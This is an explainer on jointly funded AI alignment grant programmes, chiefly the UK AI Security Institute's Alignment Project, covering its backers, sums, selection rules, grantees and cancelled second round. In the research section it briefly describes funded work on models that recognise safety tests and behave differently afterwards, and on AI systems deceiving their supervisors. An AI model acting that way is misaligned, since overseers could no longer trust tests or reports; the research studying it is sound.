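# Alignment research funds financed jointly by governments, philanthropies and AI companies

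## What a joint research fund is and why each party pays in

A joint research fund is a grant programme financed by governments, philanthropies and companies, or by at least two of these. Researchers apply to it much as they would to a research council or a charity, but several organisations have provided the money and have had to agree on who spends it. Other industries have used such funds for decades. In AI safety they date from 2023, and the largest so far is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched in July 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Most of the argument over joint funds starts from the fact that these companies build or host the systems whose dangers the research is about.

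### Alignment research and what it needs

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as intended, without unintended harmful behaviour. The Alignment Project's definition also includes keeping the systems under human oversight and control. The project thinks today's methods will probably not be enough for much more capable systems.

The research varies, and so do its costs. The first grantees announced in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. With colleagues, they study how rules and incentives around a deployed AI system could keep it in check. Theoretical work of that kind mostly needs money for salaries. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a way of training models whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which should make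 the result easier to predict. They have to test it on models of a meaningful size, which takes a lot of computing.

Little alignment research has a buyer. If a university team publishes a better way to supervise a model, every developer can use it for free, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay. Outside researchers therefore depend largely on grants. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the journalist Stan (2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan also reported that the next round of such funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings. Philanthropic money is thus not fully separate from company money, since a donor's fortune may consist of AI shares.

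Grants alone are not enough, because experiments on large models need more processors than most universities own. The most capable models also usually run only on their developers' servers, where outsiders can send requests and read the replies but cannot examine the model's internal workings. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI acknowledged that work needing frontier models (the most advanced ones) and heavy computing is often hard for independent researchers, but said that the big laboratories have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. Companies can therefore supply the computers and models that outside researchers lack, and benefit from ideas they would not have had themselves.

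### The single pot and the shared pipeline

In a single pot, the funders combine all their money and one decision-maker spends it. In a shared pipeline, they take applications together, but each may choose what its own money supports.

Suppose a government institute contributes £3 million, a foundation £2 million and an AI company £1 million. Ten teams apply for £1 million each, and a panel ranks them from 1 to 10. The combined £6 million is enough to fund six of them.

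With a single pot, the panel funds the proposals ranked 1 to 6. The institute pays half the cost of each project, the foundation a third and the company a sixth, so no project is specifically the company's. If the company wants to affect which projects are funded, it has to act earlier, by influencing which questions the call for proposals invites (agenda-setting) or who sits on the panel.

With a shared pipeline, the ranking is only advice. The institute follows it and funds projects 1, 2 and 3. The foundation prefers theory and funds 4 and 7. The company funds 9, a proposal to improve a monitoring tool that it already sells. Six projects still go ahead, but 7 and 9 replace 5 and 6, and the company alone decided to fund 9.

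How much does the company's right to choose matter? Suppose that the other two funders stick to the ranking. If the company picks number 2, they simply move down the list, and the same six projects go ahead as under the single pot. If it picks number 9, they cover 1 to 5, and the only loser is number 6. And if the company had stayed away altogether, the remaining £5 million would have paid for 1 to 5 and number 6 would have lost anyway. Compared with a single pot, the company has steered £1 million towards its own interests. Compared with no company money at all, it has added a project and displaced nothing. People who disagree about joint funds are quite often using different baselines here. (The sum also assumes that the institute would have paid its £3 million regardless, and that the same ten teams would have applied.)

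Older fields have their own terms for the two designs. *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, from ERA-LEARN, a support platform for European research partnerships, distinguishes a "virtual common pot", in which each national funder pays its successful applicants directly, from a "real common pot", in which the funders hand their contributions to a central unit. These terms describe who pays the researchers rather than who selects them, but the two tend to go together. According to ERA-LEARN's *Real Common pot*, funders using that design must accept the decisions of one joint body, even when their money then goes to researchers abroad. In philanthropy the usual term is a pooled fund. *Types of Funder Collaboratives*, a guide from Candid, an American nonprofit that gathers information on philanthropy, says that a pooled fund's staff spend the money "without distinguishing the original donor".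 Alliance magazine's *Five questions to consider before plunging into a pooled fund* treats handing over decisions as part of the definition, and reports that funders are often reluctant to do it.

The Alignment Project is formally a shared pipeline. Under its *How to apply* terms, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own conditions to its grants. Funders don't have to use these powers, so a company can still act as if it had paid into a single pot. OpenAI declared that its contribution would not influence the existing selection process and would only let the fund pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted.

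### What companies put in

Company contributions to AI research take four main forms:

- Cash, which can pay for anything, including salaries. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million.
- Cloud credits, a prepaid allowance for renting a provider's computers. AWS offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million of these.
- Model access. This can mean credits for sending requests to a commercial model, which the Alignment Project lists among its kinds of support, or permission to use a model that the developer keeps from the general public.
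- Staff time, such as technical help from a company's engineers.

Everything on this list except cash is a contribution in kind, which makes the contributions hard to add up. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a provider gives cloud credits with a face value of £5 million. Researchers use 70% of them before they expire, so the provider delivers £3.5 million of computing at list prices. If each pound of computing at list price costs the provider 40p to supply, it spends £1.4 million. If the researchers could have rented similar machines elsewhere for 60p in the pound, the credits saved them £2.1 million. The contribution will still be announced as £5 million. The credits also cannot be used to pay a doctoral student, and they tie the research to one supplier. Contributions in kind can also be undervalued. Access to a model that is not on sale has no market price, but for some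 experiments no amount of cash could replace it.

Announcements rarely make clear what each party contributed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the Alignment Project's funding as "over £15 million" and listed AWS credits separately as one of three kinds of support. The government gave no breakdown, so readers cannot tell whether the £15 million included the credits. It named Anthropic as a backer without giving any sum.

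In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) presented a larger case, a new British laboratory meant to use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The government's share was £100 million in funding, while OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. None of the companies' share is cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab is a research organisation, not a grant fund, but it shows how a headline figure can combine cash and credits as though they were the same thing.

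The chipmaker Nvidia made a similar pledge in the same month. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) put it at $50 million a year for five years, for academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), neither their names nor the terms were settled when Nvidia announced the pledge. At face value the pledge is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project, though the actual difference depends on prices that nobody has published.

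### What each party hopes to gain

A government gets a bigger programme than its own budget would buy, and some help from people who know the technology. British ministers have also aimed to get people to use AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and described alignment research as a way of tackling it. That is a respectable reason to fund the work, but it means that the government, like the companies, gains if the public is reassured.

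Joint funds appeal to philanthropies because finding reviewers and checking applicants is expensive, and a joint call lets funders share the cost while still serving their own plans. For instance, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a research call that also advances existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Schmidt Sciences told the UK government that it hoped the Alignment Project would attract able people from other fields, which would be harder for one foundation alone.

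Companies say that they want research they would not do themselves. OpenAI explained this most fully, saying that today's dominant methods may not scale, and in that case it will matter that somebody outside was working on ideas unrelated to its own. The funding is a sort of insurance, and fairly cheap at £5.6 million. Google DeepMind argued that no single laboratory can make large groups of interacting AI agents safe, since the agents will come from many organisations. Unsurprisingly, the companies do not mention the legitimacy a company gains from being seen as a partner of a trusted public body. The stated reasons are ones that organisations chose to put in announcements, so they are good evidence of what each party wants others to believe about its motives and weaker evidence of the motives themselves.

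Researchers have the simplest reason to take part. The Alignment Project offered them grants that typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and help from specialists. It also offered investment from private funders for work with commercial prospects.

### The main funds

Most of what follows concerns three joint funds. The oldest, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, belongs to an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, and it has no government money. The table omits an earlier American programme, which the National Science Foundation and Amazon funded jointly, because it supported research on fairness in AI rather than alignment.

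| Fund | Announced | Sum announced | Contributors | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI. Philanthropic: Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn | Meridian Institute; since 2025, the Frontier Model Forum |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million; £27 million by February 2026 | Public bodies: AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Companies: AWS, Anthropic, and from February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft. Others: the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller philanthropic and venture funders | AISI |
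| Multi-agent safety call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Companies: Google DeepMind, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Philanthropic: Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation. Public body: ARIA | Not specified in the announcement |

The administrator is the body that runs the call for proposals, the review and the payments. It does not have to be one of the funders, and the Meridian Institute, for example, was an administrator only.

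### Three views of company money

One view of these funds is that they put company money to public use, because a company pays for research that a public body or independent panel chooses and that would otherwise have gone unfunded. This view depends on additionality, the extent to which a contribution pays for research that would not otherwise have been done. A fund adds much less than its announced total if OpenAI would have given the same $7.5 million to the same teams directly, or if a government cuts its own spending once companies start to pay.

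A second view is that company money steers research. A reader can test this by checking who wrote the list of questions, who picked the projects, and whether the subjects or findings lean towards the contributors. In other industries, researchers have measured a "funding effect", in which studies paid for by a company tend to reach results or conclusions that favour it. It is an open question whether alignment research has a similar effect. A neutral selection panel would not remove the bias if it came from what the call for proposals left out.

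On the third view, companies pay in to improve their standing. A company could fund excellent research without trying to influence it and still gain more goodwill than it would from spending the same money on advertising. One could test this view by comparing how much a company gave with how prominently the public body thanked it, and by checking whether officials treated the company more leniently afterwards. Such leniency is a real possibility at AISI, which tests the models of some of the companies that pay into its fund.

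## The Alignment Project from its launch to the cancelled second round

The Alignment Project has run one round of grants, which AISI opened on 30 July 2025. In February 2026 AISI announced the winners and promised another round for that summer, but it later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Between the launch and the awards, the fund's announced size grew from over £15 million to over £27 million, and OpenAI provided nearly half of the increase.

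### The launch

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* says two questions defined the call: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place.

Nine organisations joined AISI as founding partners: Canada's national AI safety institute (CAISI) and CIFAR, also from Canada; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and ARIA from Britain; the companies AWS and Anthropic; and Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

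Only two contributions came with a figure. CAISI would give C$1 million through CIFAR (Government of Canada, 2025), and AWS would give cloud credits worth up to £5 million. The Canadian government also put the whole fund at C$29 million, or £15.9 million, which is more exact than the British figure of "over £15 million". At that exchange rate, Canada's share was about £550,000, or 3% of the total.

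Anthropic's contribution was less clear. Its co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the project in the UK government's announcement but did not say what the company would contribute. According to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report in the AI policy publication Transformer, both AWS and Anthropic were providing computing resources. That would fit with AISI's offer of credits for sending requests to commercial models, but AISI did not say which developers had supplied the credits.

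At its launch, the project also promised venture capital. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, explained that private funders might invest in for-profit applicants in return for a stake, while universities and nonprofits would typically get grants. The fund was therefore partly a way to introduce start-ups to investors.

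The Alignment Project's £15 million (about $20 million) was large by the standards of alignment grants but small for a public research programme. Transformer compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had put into technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was also Transformer's main funder.) By contrast, ARIA alone had already announced £59 million for its own Safeguarded AI programme.

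### Eight hundred applications and a funding gap

Applications closed on 10 September, six weeks after the launch, and AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November. In *Alex HT's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, Alex HT wrote that the project was looking to distribute its £15 million within six months. Alex HT also listed Google DeepMind as a collaborator. The company is not on the official lists of backers, although one of the fund's advisers works there.

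The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their proposals, and then sent the full versions to expert reviewers and a board. Sixty projects in eight countries received funding, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

The Alignment Project was short of money before it announced its awards. On 27 November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, appealed for funders on Bluesky. He wrote that the team had about 100 very promising applications and a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million (Irving, 2025).

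If Irving was counting from the original £15 million, the promising applications would have cost a total of £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 each. Irving's "about 100" is close to the 101 on the shortlist, so the appeal seems to have covered nearly everyone who reached the second stage. Irving was raising money and so had a reason to judge the unfunded proposals generously.

By February 2026 the fund had secured another £12 million, which left it £1 million to £5 million short of Irving's target. At £300,000 per project, that shortfall should have left 3 to 17 projects unfunded, but 41 of the shortlisted proposals missed out. Perhaps the reviewers rejected some proposals that Irving had thought promising, the winners' budgets were larger than average, or some of the £27 million was not available for grants. Any of these would explain the difference, so the 41 proposals did not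 necessarily all fail for lack of money.

The UK government announced the expansion and the 60 awards together, as the AI Impact Summit in India was ending. OpenAI's £5.6 million was the only new contribution with a stated amount. The other new partners were Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The remaining £6.4 million must come from these partners and any extra money from the founding partners.

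### What the £27 million covers

The announcements give the following picture of who contributed what.

| Backer | Joined | Contribution announced | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, through AISI | July 2025 | Grants and staff time | No separate figure |
| CAISI, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Grants for Canadian research | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| AWS | July 2025 | Cloud credits | Up to £5 million |
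| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, according to Transformer | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, UKRI, ARIA | July 2025 | Not itemised | None |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Cash | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Support" | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Not itemised | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Help with administering OpenAI's grant | None |

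OpenAI and Canada account for about £6.2 million, or 23% of the total. If the total includes AWS's credits at full face value, the share with a known source rises to 41%. The rest is a mixture of public, philanthropic and company money in unknown proportions. The British taxpayer may well be the largest contributor, but neither government announcement gave the British share. Companies provided at least 21% of the fund, which is OpenAI's share, but their total share can't be worked out from the published figures.

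It is unclear whether the £27 million was all cash, as the organisations involved have described it in different ways. The UK government called it money "available" for alignment research, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) called it "total support". Later, on The Alignment Project's home page, AISI wrote that the first round had "awarded" over £27 million to more than 60 projects. After leaving AISI, Irving and several colleagues called The Alignment Project a £30 million project.

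The stronger evidence suggests that the AWS computing credits were additional to the original £15 million. The AI Security Institute told applicants that £15 million was available to distribute to successful proposals, and described a separate computing budget "with AWS and other providers". CIFAR's *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) also listed the credits as an addition to the fund. However, the Canadian government named AWS as part of the coalition investing the £15.9 million, and AWS is not known to have given anything other than credits.

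It is unclear how much of the £27 million was cash. AISI's application terms on The Alignment Project's website allowed it to make up each award from a mixture of cash, computing credits and expert help. If all £27 million was cash, the 60 projects received an average of £450,000 each. If it included £5 million of credits, the average cash grant was about £367,000. Both averages are well within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million, so the range doesn't show how much was cash either. The £27 million is most safely described as the total announced support for the fund, with an unknown part of it in kind.

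### The research

The 60 projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and several have little to do with how AI companies currently train their models. One of the larger ideas comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the fund's advisory board. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should have no aims of its own, which is supposed to reduce the risk that it deceives users. The system also tracks where its information from the web originated and how far to trust it.

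A second project studies models' ability to tell when they are undergoing safety tests. A model that can do this may behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which would make the result of little value. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, has funding from the British government for five full-time researchers to work on the project for two years. The work is directly useful to AISI, which also tests models.

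Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests. A tester who tries 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. But if the public sends the model 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Amii, the Alberta research institute where Jiang is a fellow, explained that other fields already have statistical tools for rare events, but AI researchers have made little use of them (Amii, 2026). One common method is to test mostly on the inputs most likely to cause a failure, then adjust the estimate to account for that selection.

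Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, proposes to train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. The simulation's underlying parameters are known exactly, so researchers can compare them with what a model has learned. They can't easily do this with text from the internet, because they don't know the true structure behind it. The results may help explain how models learn in general, but such research also has to test whether they carry over to language.

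Jiang and Kahn have two of the four Canadian grants, which show how the shared pipeline works. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that CIFAR funded the four projects under its own research programme for CAISI. Each gets C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, along with computing resources and expert support, and may get a second year. The first year costs C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 of Canada's C$1 million pledge would extend only two of the projects. Canada had reserved its contribution for Canadian research from the start, so the money could not have funded even the best proposal from, say, Kenya or Japan.

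It is too early to judge the round by its findings. AISI expected a typical project to last a year, so one that began around the February announcement would finish in early 2027. The ELLIS Institute's project will take until about 2028. AISI requires a final report only when a project ends, though teams may publish papers well before then. The fund's home page, which AISI rewrote after the first round, lists no results so far.

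### The second round

In February 2026 both AISI and the government said that applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI repeated this on its research priorities page. It later replaced the promise on the fund's home page with a notice that applications were closed, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", and that it expected to run further academic grant programmes instead.

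The notice does not call the second round cancelled and leaves open a return in 2027 or later, but for researchers who had planned to apply in the summer, the effect was much the same as a cancellation. It is also unclear whether the "further academic grant programmes" will involve companies. A 2025 version of the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page described the earlier Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and an earlier set of systemic safety grants, which supported 20 projects. AISI named no company as a funder of either. If the new programmes follow that pattern, AISI will still fund outside research but will have given up, at least for now, the joint funding arrangement that made the Alignment Project unusual.

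AISI gave no reason for the change. The money may have run out. If the first round awarded over £27 million, according to the home page, it used up everything the backers had announced, and a second round would have needed new pledges. Irving's appeal in November 2025 suggests that pledges were not easy to collect even for the first round.

The government was also reorganising. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a parliamentary committee chair's letter of 4 September, addressed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". The address suggests that DSIT had merged with another department or changed its name. There is no direct evidence that this reorganisation delayed the fund, although reorganisations often delay spending decisions.

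### Irving's departure and the founding of Resolution

The people who had run the fund were leaving as well. In 2026 Irving left AISI to co-found Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California, and become its chief scientist. Two members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also co-founded it, and Resolution announced that more of the team would follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution, originally called Sequent, plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

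Its founders want stronger grounds for confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it, through mathematical theory and experiments, with AI systems doing much of the work. They argue that existing theory groups are too small to influence how companies build the most advanced models, and that ideas from separate groups would develop faster in one organisation. A large organisation is also easier for donors to fund, and can spread the cost of the security it may need before developers will share their best models.

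The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They decided against it partly because they might find that alignment is harder than the companies hope, and it is easier "to be loud from the outside". They also thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. They wrote much less in their announcement about why they didn't stay in government. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host introduced Irving as someone who had been advising government, and Irving replied that he had been part of government.

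Money was less of an obstacle for Resolution than it had been for the Alignment Project. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the whole grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's announced total. The guaranteed part alone is three times that total. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after its launch, though it had 800 applications to read and, by the end, fifteen backers besides AISI.

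Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so Resolution is not a joint fund. Most of the money will pay for Resolution's own staff and computers. A small part of the guaranteed sum is for grants to other alignment researchers, which may support a few of those who had hoped to apply to AISI's second round. Resolution will choose whom to fund, without government involvement or an open call on the scale of AISI's.

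AISI's alignment researchers had read the applications, and the fund assigned each shortlisted applicant an AISI researcher to help with the proposal and keep in touch with the project afterwards. Losing Irving and several others must have made another such round harder to run, but neither AISI nor Resolution has linked the departures to the cancellation. AISI's notice is undated, so the decision to drop the round could have come first and made leaving more attractive. The departures matter for the existing grants in either case, because AISI had promised its grantees regular contact with its alignment experts, some of whom now work for Resolution.

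## How the Alignment Project chooses projects and sets terms

Under AISI's published rules for the 2025 round, its own staff had most of the influence over which proposals got through, but the other funders, including the companies, had a say near the end. In a hypothetical example, Dr Shah, a computer scientist at a British university, wants £400,000 to spend 16 months testing whether a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

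### Eligibility and background checks

Shah's university qualifies because it can receive money from Britain's research councils, and a foreign university would qualify if it could receive money from its own country's equivalent. Shah needs an employment contract with the university that covers the whole grant, so a doctoral student usually could not lead the project. The AI Security Institute checks that the university is legally registered and financially sound, partly with Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants.

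Companies may also have a role in these checks. Shah has to agree to give AISI and its funding partners whatever information they need for them. The Alignment Project's guidance for applicants lets "AISI and partners" remove an application if the information doesn't satisfy them. This power is narrow because the grounds AISI gave were financial instability, fraud risk and ineligibility. An established university is unlikely to be removed on any of these grounds, though a new nonprofit might be.

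### The expression of interest

Shah then fills in a form called an expression of interest. It allows up to 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on what the project will produce and when, and 200 on the budget. Shah also lists up to five relevant earlier works and picks the research priority that best fits the project.

AISI's Research Sponsors, the experts it assigns to projects, review the form against five criteria:

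- Relevance: the project serves the fund's objectives, preferably through one of its research priorities.
- Feasibility: the method, timetable and budget are realistic.
- Innovation: the idea goes beyond a small improvement on existing work.
- Actionability: the project will produce something definite that others can use.
- Capacity: the team has the skills and record to deliver it.

A proposal must meet all five criteria, so a strong idea from a team with no record should fail. AISI did not publish weights or pass marks, and told applicants that it judged the forms "holistically". The rules don't specify how a reviewer should choose between two proposals that meet every criterion. AISI planned to announce the results about a week after the deadline, and gave rejected applicants no individual feedback.

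Most applications were rejected before the shortlist. They account for about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections, and the other 41 came later. The published procedure gives companies no part in scoring expressions of interest, so if AISI followed it, companies had no part in about 94% of the rejections.

The criteria could still favour research that companies want. The actionability criterion required applicants to consider how their work fitted "industry or regulatory needs", and relevance depended partly on AISI's list of priorities. AISI explained in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers), that the list was most detailed where its own teams or their collaborators had already worked. Many of the questions were about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Shah's proposal fits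 that description, so AISI's priorities give it an advantage that doesn't depend on any company.

AISI also welcomed ideas from outside the list and suggested looking at the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic pays into the fund, but the other two do not appear among its backers, so the suggestion seems intended more as background reading than as a favour to a contributor.

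### Revising the proposal

Shah makes the shortlist, and AISI assigns a Research Sponsor who knows the subject. Over three or four weeks the sponsor comments on the aims, methods, risks and budget, and makes a final check before Shah submits the full application.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, minor equipment, computing and travel. A university can claim 20% of its labour costs for overheads, such as offices and administration, without further paperwork, or submit its own calculation. If Shah's project spends £300,000 on staff, the university can add £60,000 for overheads, which leaves £40,000 of the £400,000 for everything else.

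Shah cannot use any of the money for lobbying. AISI's definition of lobbying covers attempts to influence parliament, government or legislation, so a grantee could not spend the grant campaigning for stricter or weaker regulation of AI companies. Under its criteria, AISI does welcome research that gives policymakers useful information.

AISI keeps the sponsor off the panel that assesses the final application to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it funded. But the sponsor has already had plenty of influence on the proposal by then. If the sponsor prefers a different experiment, Shah has a strong reason to agree, because the sponsor knows what AISI wants and Shah doesn't. The sponsor is a government employee, and under the rules no company takes part in this step.

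### The panel, the board and the funders

Next, a formal assessment panel reviews Shah's full application and makes a recommendation. The Selection Board Panel then decides whether to fund it. When AISI announced the awards, it referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which are probably the same two bodies.

The companies' clearest opportunity to influence funding is in the review of applications. Under The Alignment Project's guidance, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final funding decisions are based on the reviews. In its answers to applicants' questions, the AI Security Institute says more cautiously that "certain funders" may use additional scoring methods.

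Neither version defines the effect of a funder's score. If a company gave Shah's proposal a low score, the Selection Board might treat the score as advice and approve the project anyway. The company might decline to fund the project while another funder pays for it. Or the low score might be enough to reject the proposal, which would give the company a veto. The wording allows all three, but the second fits best with the rest of the rules, because they treat the funders as separate organisations with their own requirements.

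It is also unclear whether a company could pay for a proposal that the panel had rejected. AISI told applicants that the Selection Board determines funding decisions, which suggests that a company can choose only among the proposals that the board approves.

A company may gain from the right to review applications even if it never scores any. It could learn a good deal about where outside researchers are heading from 101 detailed proposals. Applications contain unpublished research ideas, and some funders have large alignment teams working on the same problems. AISI asked applicants to let it and its partners process the data in their forms, but its guidance set no limit on what partners could do with the ideas they read.

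### Why it resembles a shared pipeline

Because the Alignment Project's funding is not a single pot, it might matter to Shah which backer pays for the project. AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last 4 to 6 months, while Alignment Project projects in general could last 6 to 24 months. Shah's proposal, at 16 months, therefore suits the other backers better than it suits AISI.

AISI did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that it planned to make the awards in November and the British government's financial year ends on 31 March, a deadline that a private foundation does not have.

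Contract terms may also depend on the funder. Shah's university would sign its agreement with "the funder(s)", which may mean AISI, another backer or several together. According to The Alignment Project's page on how to apply, AISI's agreement is standard and non-negotiable, but other funders may issue different terms. Only some funders accept applications from for-profit companies. The clearest example of a funder acting separately is Canada, which made four separate grants, including one to the statistician Linglong Kong, according to Amii.

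AISI may not have kept to this distinction once it chose the winners. The ELLIS Institute has two years of British government money for its project, four times the longest period AISI recommended for its own grants. Grantees also tend to describe the fund as one body. Stanford's management science and engineering department, for example, announced in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* that AISI had chosen two projects involving its staff, and named no other funder. One is Benjamin Van Roy's mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. The other, led by John Duchi, is about the data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

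AISI may have paid for both Stanford projects itself, or the department may have seen no need to explain a complicated coalition in a short news item. Most likely, the fund's rules set up a shared pipeline, but in practice AISI spends a large part of the money and some partners accept its choices.

### OpenAI's promise not to influence selection

OpenAI presented itself as one of those partners when it promised that its money would only pay for additional projects that had already been vetted and would not "influence the existing process". The scoring clause is consistent with this promise because funders don't have to use it.

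The dates support OpenAI's account of its influence on selection. Shortlisted applicants had until 15 October 2025 to submit full proposals, and AISI planned to decide by 19 November. A week after that date, Geoffrey Irving was publicly seeking money for applications he already considered very promising. By the time OpenAI announced its grant three months later, few selection decisions were left to influence. OpenAI and AISI may have started negotiating well before the announcement, but probably not until after the call for proposals and the shortlist.

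OpenAI's wording leaves open whether AISI or OpenAI chose which approved projects OpenAI's money would fund. At £450,000 a project, the fund's highest plausible average, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. If 20 approved proposals were still waiting for money, AISI could have funded the best 12, or OpenAI could have picked the 12 it liked. Either way, OpenAI would have increased the number of vetted projects that got funding. If OpenAI did the picking, it could still argue that it hadn't influenced the review, although it would have decided which eight proposals missed out.

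The first arrangement fits OpenAI's statement better. OpenAI praised AISI's ability to direct the money and presented its own contribution as an addition to AISI's programme, which would be odd if OpenAI had picked the projects itself. However, OpenAI did not describe how its money reached particular grantees.

OpenAI could also speak only for itself. Anthropic and AWS had been partners since the launch, so they could have used the scoring clause throughout the round. AWS also offered computing credits, and applicants could ask for dedicated hardware for safety or security reasons. When the AI Security Institute answered applicants' questions in August 2025, it had not yet explained how it would allocate the credits. If AWS had to approve requests, it could have affected which experiments went ahead even if it scored no proposals.

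The AI Security Institute announced the awards without saying who sat on the panel and the board, which funders scored applications, or which funder paid for each grant. These details would settle most of the open questions. The Canadian grants are a rare case in which the payer is clear. Unless the funder of each grant is published, nobody outside the fund can check whether the projects that companies paid for differ from the rest in subject or results. Publishing this information would take little effort, and it would help OpenAI more than anyone if its promise is accurate.

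### Ownership and publication

After the board approves Shah's project, the university has to sign the funding agreement. The terms AISI described to applicants are its general ones, so another funder's agreement could be stricter or looser.

The university owns any intellectual property that the project produces. In return, it gives the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use the work and to let others use it. AISI also calls the licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable. If Shah's team writes a program that detects when an AI system is misleading its supervisor, the university can sell the program but can't promise any buyer exclusive use, because the Alignment Project could pass it on to Microsoft or Anthropic for free.

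This matters little for most alignment research, because the team will publish its method and anyone can use it. Free use by developers is arguably the goal, since a safety technique does no good unless the companies that train the largest models adopt it. The licence matters more for software or a patent that a university could have sold. AISI's guidance does not specify which organisation holds the licence for the coalition, or whether member companies can automatically use the work.

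Limits on publication could matter much more. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and that they should check the funder's requirements before releasing results. Under those rules, a company could ask to read or even approve a paper before publication.

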